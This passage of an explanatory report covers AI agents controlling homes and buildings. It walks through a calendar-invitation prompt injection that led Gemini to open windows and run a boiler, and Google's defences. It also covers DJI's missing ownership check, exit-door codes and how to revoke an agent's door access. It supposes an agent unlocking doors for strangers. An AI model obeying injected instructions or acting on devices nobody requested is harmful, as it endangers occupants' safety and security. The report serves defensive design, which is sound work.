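The last column is an estimate, because nobody tested the recommended defences together. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and several months of preparation. This lowers the average to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in less than a month, the average would be 1.33, and the risk for the windows would go back up to "high". This possibility deserves attention because attackers who adapted to the defences of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0, did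 better in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and kept them private while it worked on defences. Google now requires users to confirm risky operations, including device control. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for injected instructions. It reran the original attacks along with many variations and concluded that the defences worked, but its response gives no success rates.

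Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. When the study became public in August, Google said it had fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority (2025). That claim does not cover prompt injection in general, and Google has since written that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

### A permitted action that nobody requested

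The usual access checks would have passed. The homeowner was logged in to her own account and had allowed Gemini to control her windows, so the home service received a valid command from an authorised assistant. But nothing checked that she had requested it, so Gemini became a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf of the invitation's sender.

Least privilege helps only a little here. A homeowner should remove the assistant's permission to open her windows if she never opens them by voice, but otherwise she has to leave it in place. Checking that permission doesn't establish whether she wants the window open now.

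### Which remedy would have helped?

Confirmation for each action would have stopped all three device attacks if the homeowner had read the prompts. But Google advertises that Gemini for Home can take several commands at once, such as turning off the lights everywhere except the bedroom. In a house with 12 lamps, a prompt for each lamp would make that feature useless. Someone who gives 30 commands a day would see almost 11,000 prompts a year, and would probably approve a malicious one out of habit. Requiring confirmation only for windows, outside doors and the boiler might reduce that to two prompts a day.

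The confirmation also has to name the action. In the experiments, a thank-you was enough to trigger the command, so a casual "yes" later in the conversation should not count as approval. For an outside door, the owner should confirm on a second device, as the director does for the records room.

**Blocking device control after the assistant reads outside text** works without anyone having to pay attention. Once Gemini has read an invitation, an email or a shared document, ordinary software disables the home agent for the rest of the conversation. Nassi and colleagues recommend a similar policy. This block would have stopped all three device attacks, since each began with Gemini reading the calendar.

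It would also block requests such as "When is my first meeting? Turn the heating on an hour before." A homeowner who checked her calendar could not switch off the kitchen light until she started a new conversation. On a speaker that listens all day, the end of a conversation is hard to define. The block must also cover Gemini's saved memory, because an injected instruction stored there could reappear in a conversation that never uses the calendar. Information-flow control would allow more requests but is harder to build.

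Nassi and colleagues suggest a compromise. The software works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asks the user only if the two results differ. A question about upcoming events should never lead to a window command, so the difference would reveal the attack. The heating request would also produce a difference, but the homeowner would only have to confirm it once. The check requires extra computing and would raise some false alarms, because a model may give different answers to the same request.

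**Limits built into the device** apply regardless of what the assistant has read. The boiler's controller can cap the water temperature and switch the boiler off after an hour. A window motor can be set to open no more than ten centimetres on a remote command. But with a limit of one hour per command, 24 commands could still run the boiler all day, so the controller should also limit its total running time per day. The assistant must not be able to change these settings, for the same reason that it must not be able to edit its own permissions.

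| Remedy | The invitation attack | A misheard command | A stolen login, used without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Stops it, if the owner reads the prompt | Stops it, if the owner reads the prompt | Helps only if the device's server requires it |
| No device control after outside text | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Limits in the device | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

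Blocking device control is the best defence against the invitation because it works even when the homeowner is distracted. Device limits should be used as well, since they also cover mistakes and thefts that don't involve outside text. Confirmation is best kept for the few actions that could let somebody in or hurt someone.

### The DJI case: a missing ownership check

In February 2026, a different check turned out to be missing at DJI, a Chinese maker of drones and robot vacuums. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote his own app. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the credentials for his vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries,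 including their cameras, microphones and maps of the homes.

The vacuums exchange messages with DJI through a central server. Each device has its own channels, and an app subscribes to them to receive the device's messages. DroneXL (2026) explains that the server checked whether an app had logged in but not which devices its user owned, so any logged-in customer could subscribe to every device's channels. DJI pointed out that it encrypted the connections, which protects messages from eavesdroppers on the way to the server, but Azdoufal received them from the server itself.

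The missing rule is short. A server should accept a request from user u concerning device d only if

d ∈ D(u),

where D(u) is the set of devices that currently belong to u. Azdoufal's set contained one vacuum. The server has to apply the rule to every subscription and every command, and it has to keep the sets up to date. If someone sells a vacuum with a camera, the seller must lose access as soon as the buyer registers it.

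| Question | Gemini | DJI |
|---|---|---|
| Was the login genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| Could this login perform this kind of action? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the device belong to the user? | Yes | No, except for one vacuum |
| Did the user ask for the action? | No | Yes, in the demonstration |

The remedies for the invitation attack would not have fixed DJI's servers, because Azdoufal could have confirmed every command himself and no outsider's text was involved. An ownership check would not have stopped the invitation attack, since the homeowner owned the windows.

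The AI assistant did what Azdoufal asked, and the fault was in DJI's servers. But the same fault affects an AI agent that holds such a credential. If he had told an agent to start "the vacuum" and it had picked the wrong one from the list, it could have turned on a camera in a stranger's home.

### How well established is the DJI case?

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* confirms a "backend validation issue" that affected the Romo and some of its power stations, but doesn't give the number of devices. The figures come from a demonstration Azdoufal gave Sean Hollister of The Verge, described in *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them* (2026). Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had catalogued 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages. Counting the power stations, he had access to over 10,000 devices. Many other reports,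 including Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026), repeat these findings and so add little independent support.

DJI's account of the repair is less convincing. It says it found the problem itself in late January and deployed updates on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL reports that a spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still responding, including the reporter's own review unit. DJI later explained that the first update had not reached all its servers. A company that adds an ownership check should therefore test it on every server by logging in as one customer and trying to access another's device.

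DJI found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that, according to DJI, nearly all of the few people who used the flaw were security researchers. That is reassuring, but someone other than a researcher may also have used it.

The Romo also had its own device limit, a PIN for viewing the camera, but a separate flaw let a user watch without entering it. DJI had patched this flaw by late February, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). DJI now advertises end-to-end encryption and requires explicit consent for remote viewing (DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*). If only the owner's phone can decrypt the video, a server that sends it to the wrong customer reveals much less.

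### Why buildings are different

Nassi and colleagues rate the operational impact of opening a window as minor because the owner can close it again, but closing it does not undo a burglary that happened while it was open. Railway could give its customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, but no grace period can reverse what happens once the wrong person has come through a door.

People locked out of their company's mail by mistake can wait for an administrator, but people locked inside a burning building cannot. Building rules therefore restrict what any lock may do, whoever controls it. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace safety agency, requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times "without keys, tools, or special knowledge". Washington State also prohibits any device on an exit door whose failure could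 restrict the door's emergency use (Washington Administrative Code's *Exit doors must be readily opened from the inside* (2018)).

When the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock opens and a fail-secure one stays locked. iDigHardware (2022), a website about door hardware and building codes, warns that a fail-safe lock on an outside door lets anyone into the building during a power cut. A fire exit doesn't necessarily need a fail-safe lock, because a fail-secure lock keeps strangers out while still letting people inside leave by pushing a bar or turning a handle. American Locksets, which sells fail-secure locks, recommends them for server rooms for the same reason.

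Electromagnetic locks are an exception, because a magnet holds the door shut and there is no latch for a handle to release. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* notes that they are always fail-safe and that codes require a separate release device to let people out.

### A fire exit and a server room

Suppose the director's firm has a fire exit to the street and a server room on an interior corridor. Both doors have fail-secure locks with mechanical handles on the inside. The assistant can unlock the fire exit from the outside for deliveries, and the server room for visiting technicians. One afternoon it begins unlocking doors for strangers, and the director revokes its access.

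| Event | Fire exit | Server room |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure | Opens from inside; stays locked from the street | Opens from inside; stays locked from the corridor, except with a mechanical key |
| Fire alarm | Opens from inside, then closes and latches | Opens from inside; firefighters use a key |
| The assistant's access is revoked | Still opens from inside; locks again from the street | Still opens from inside; locks again from the corridor, but staff cards still work |

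Revoking the assistant's access should therefore end any entry it had granted, but people should still be able to leave through both doors as before. The door controller has to relock the doors itself, because the firm can't rely on the assistant to send a final command. The controller should also cancel any unlocking the assistant has scheduled. If technicians were due at three o'clock, a member of staff can let them in.

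The controller must not extend a door's bolt while the door is open, and it should alert somebody if a door does not close. A fire door has to be closed and latched during a fire to hold back smoke and flames (Drake, 2018, *ShortCodes Module 5*), so the assistant should never be able to prop one open, even when it is unlocked.

The two doors respond in almost the same way, but the dangerous mistakes differ. At the server room, the worst mistake is to confuse revoking the assistant's access with cutting the power. If the room had an electromagnetic lock, switching off the door system to stop the assistant would release the lock, and anyone in the corridor could walk in. At the fire exit, the worst mistake is to make the way out depend on software. If an electromagnetic lock there opened only when a button sent a message through the assistant's system, shutting that system down could trap people.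 The button should cut power to the magnet directly.

Stairwells need a different rule, because people who enter one during a fire may find smoke below and have to go back to another floor. According to iDigHardware, the 2024 International Building Code requires electric locks on stairwell doors to be fail-safe. They must release when emergency personnel or a fire alarm sends a signal, or when the power fails. Revoking the assistant's access should not affect any of these triggers, and the assistant should never have had permission to block them. The same applies to a general lockdown command, which may keep people out but must not stop them from leaving.

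### What is missing from real facilities

The advice about the two doors is inferred from building rules and the earlier cases, and no experiment has tested it with an AI agent. As of October 2026, no known published field trial has measured how safely AI agents control doors, ventilation or industrial machinery in working buildings and plants. The Gemini experiments took place on the researchers' own premises, and the DJI devices were household products.

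Results from homes may overstate or understate the risk in other buildings. Commercial buildings often have staff who notice an open door and controllers with their own limits, which could make an attack less harmful. But one account may control hundreds of doors, and the assistant's mistakes affect people who did not choose it. In a factory, stopping a machine halfway through a process can be dangerous, so each machine would need its own safe response to revocation.

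A short trial without accidents would prove little, just as it proves little when an assistant ignores 100 injected emails. An agent that sends 1,000 door commands a day and makes no mistake in 30 days could still have an error rate of about one wrong door every ten days.

A building owner could first test the agent with the locks disconnected from it. The agent would process real requests and record the commands it would have sent, while staff operated the doors as before. The owner could then add planted calendar invitations, lost connections and sudden revocations, and count the commands that would have wrongly opened a door, the legitimate requests refused and the confirmations staff approved without reading. The doors would still need a supervised test with the power off and people on both sides.
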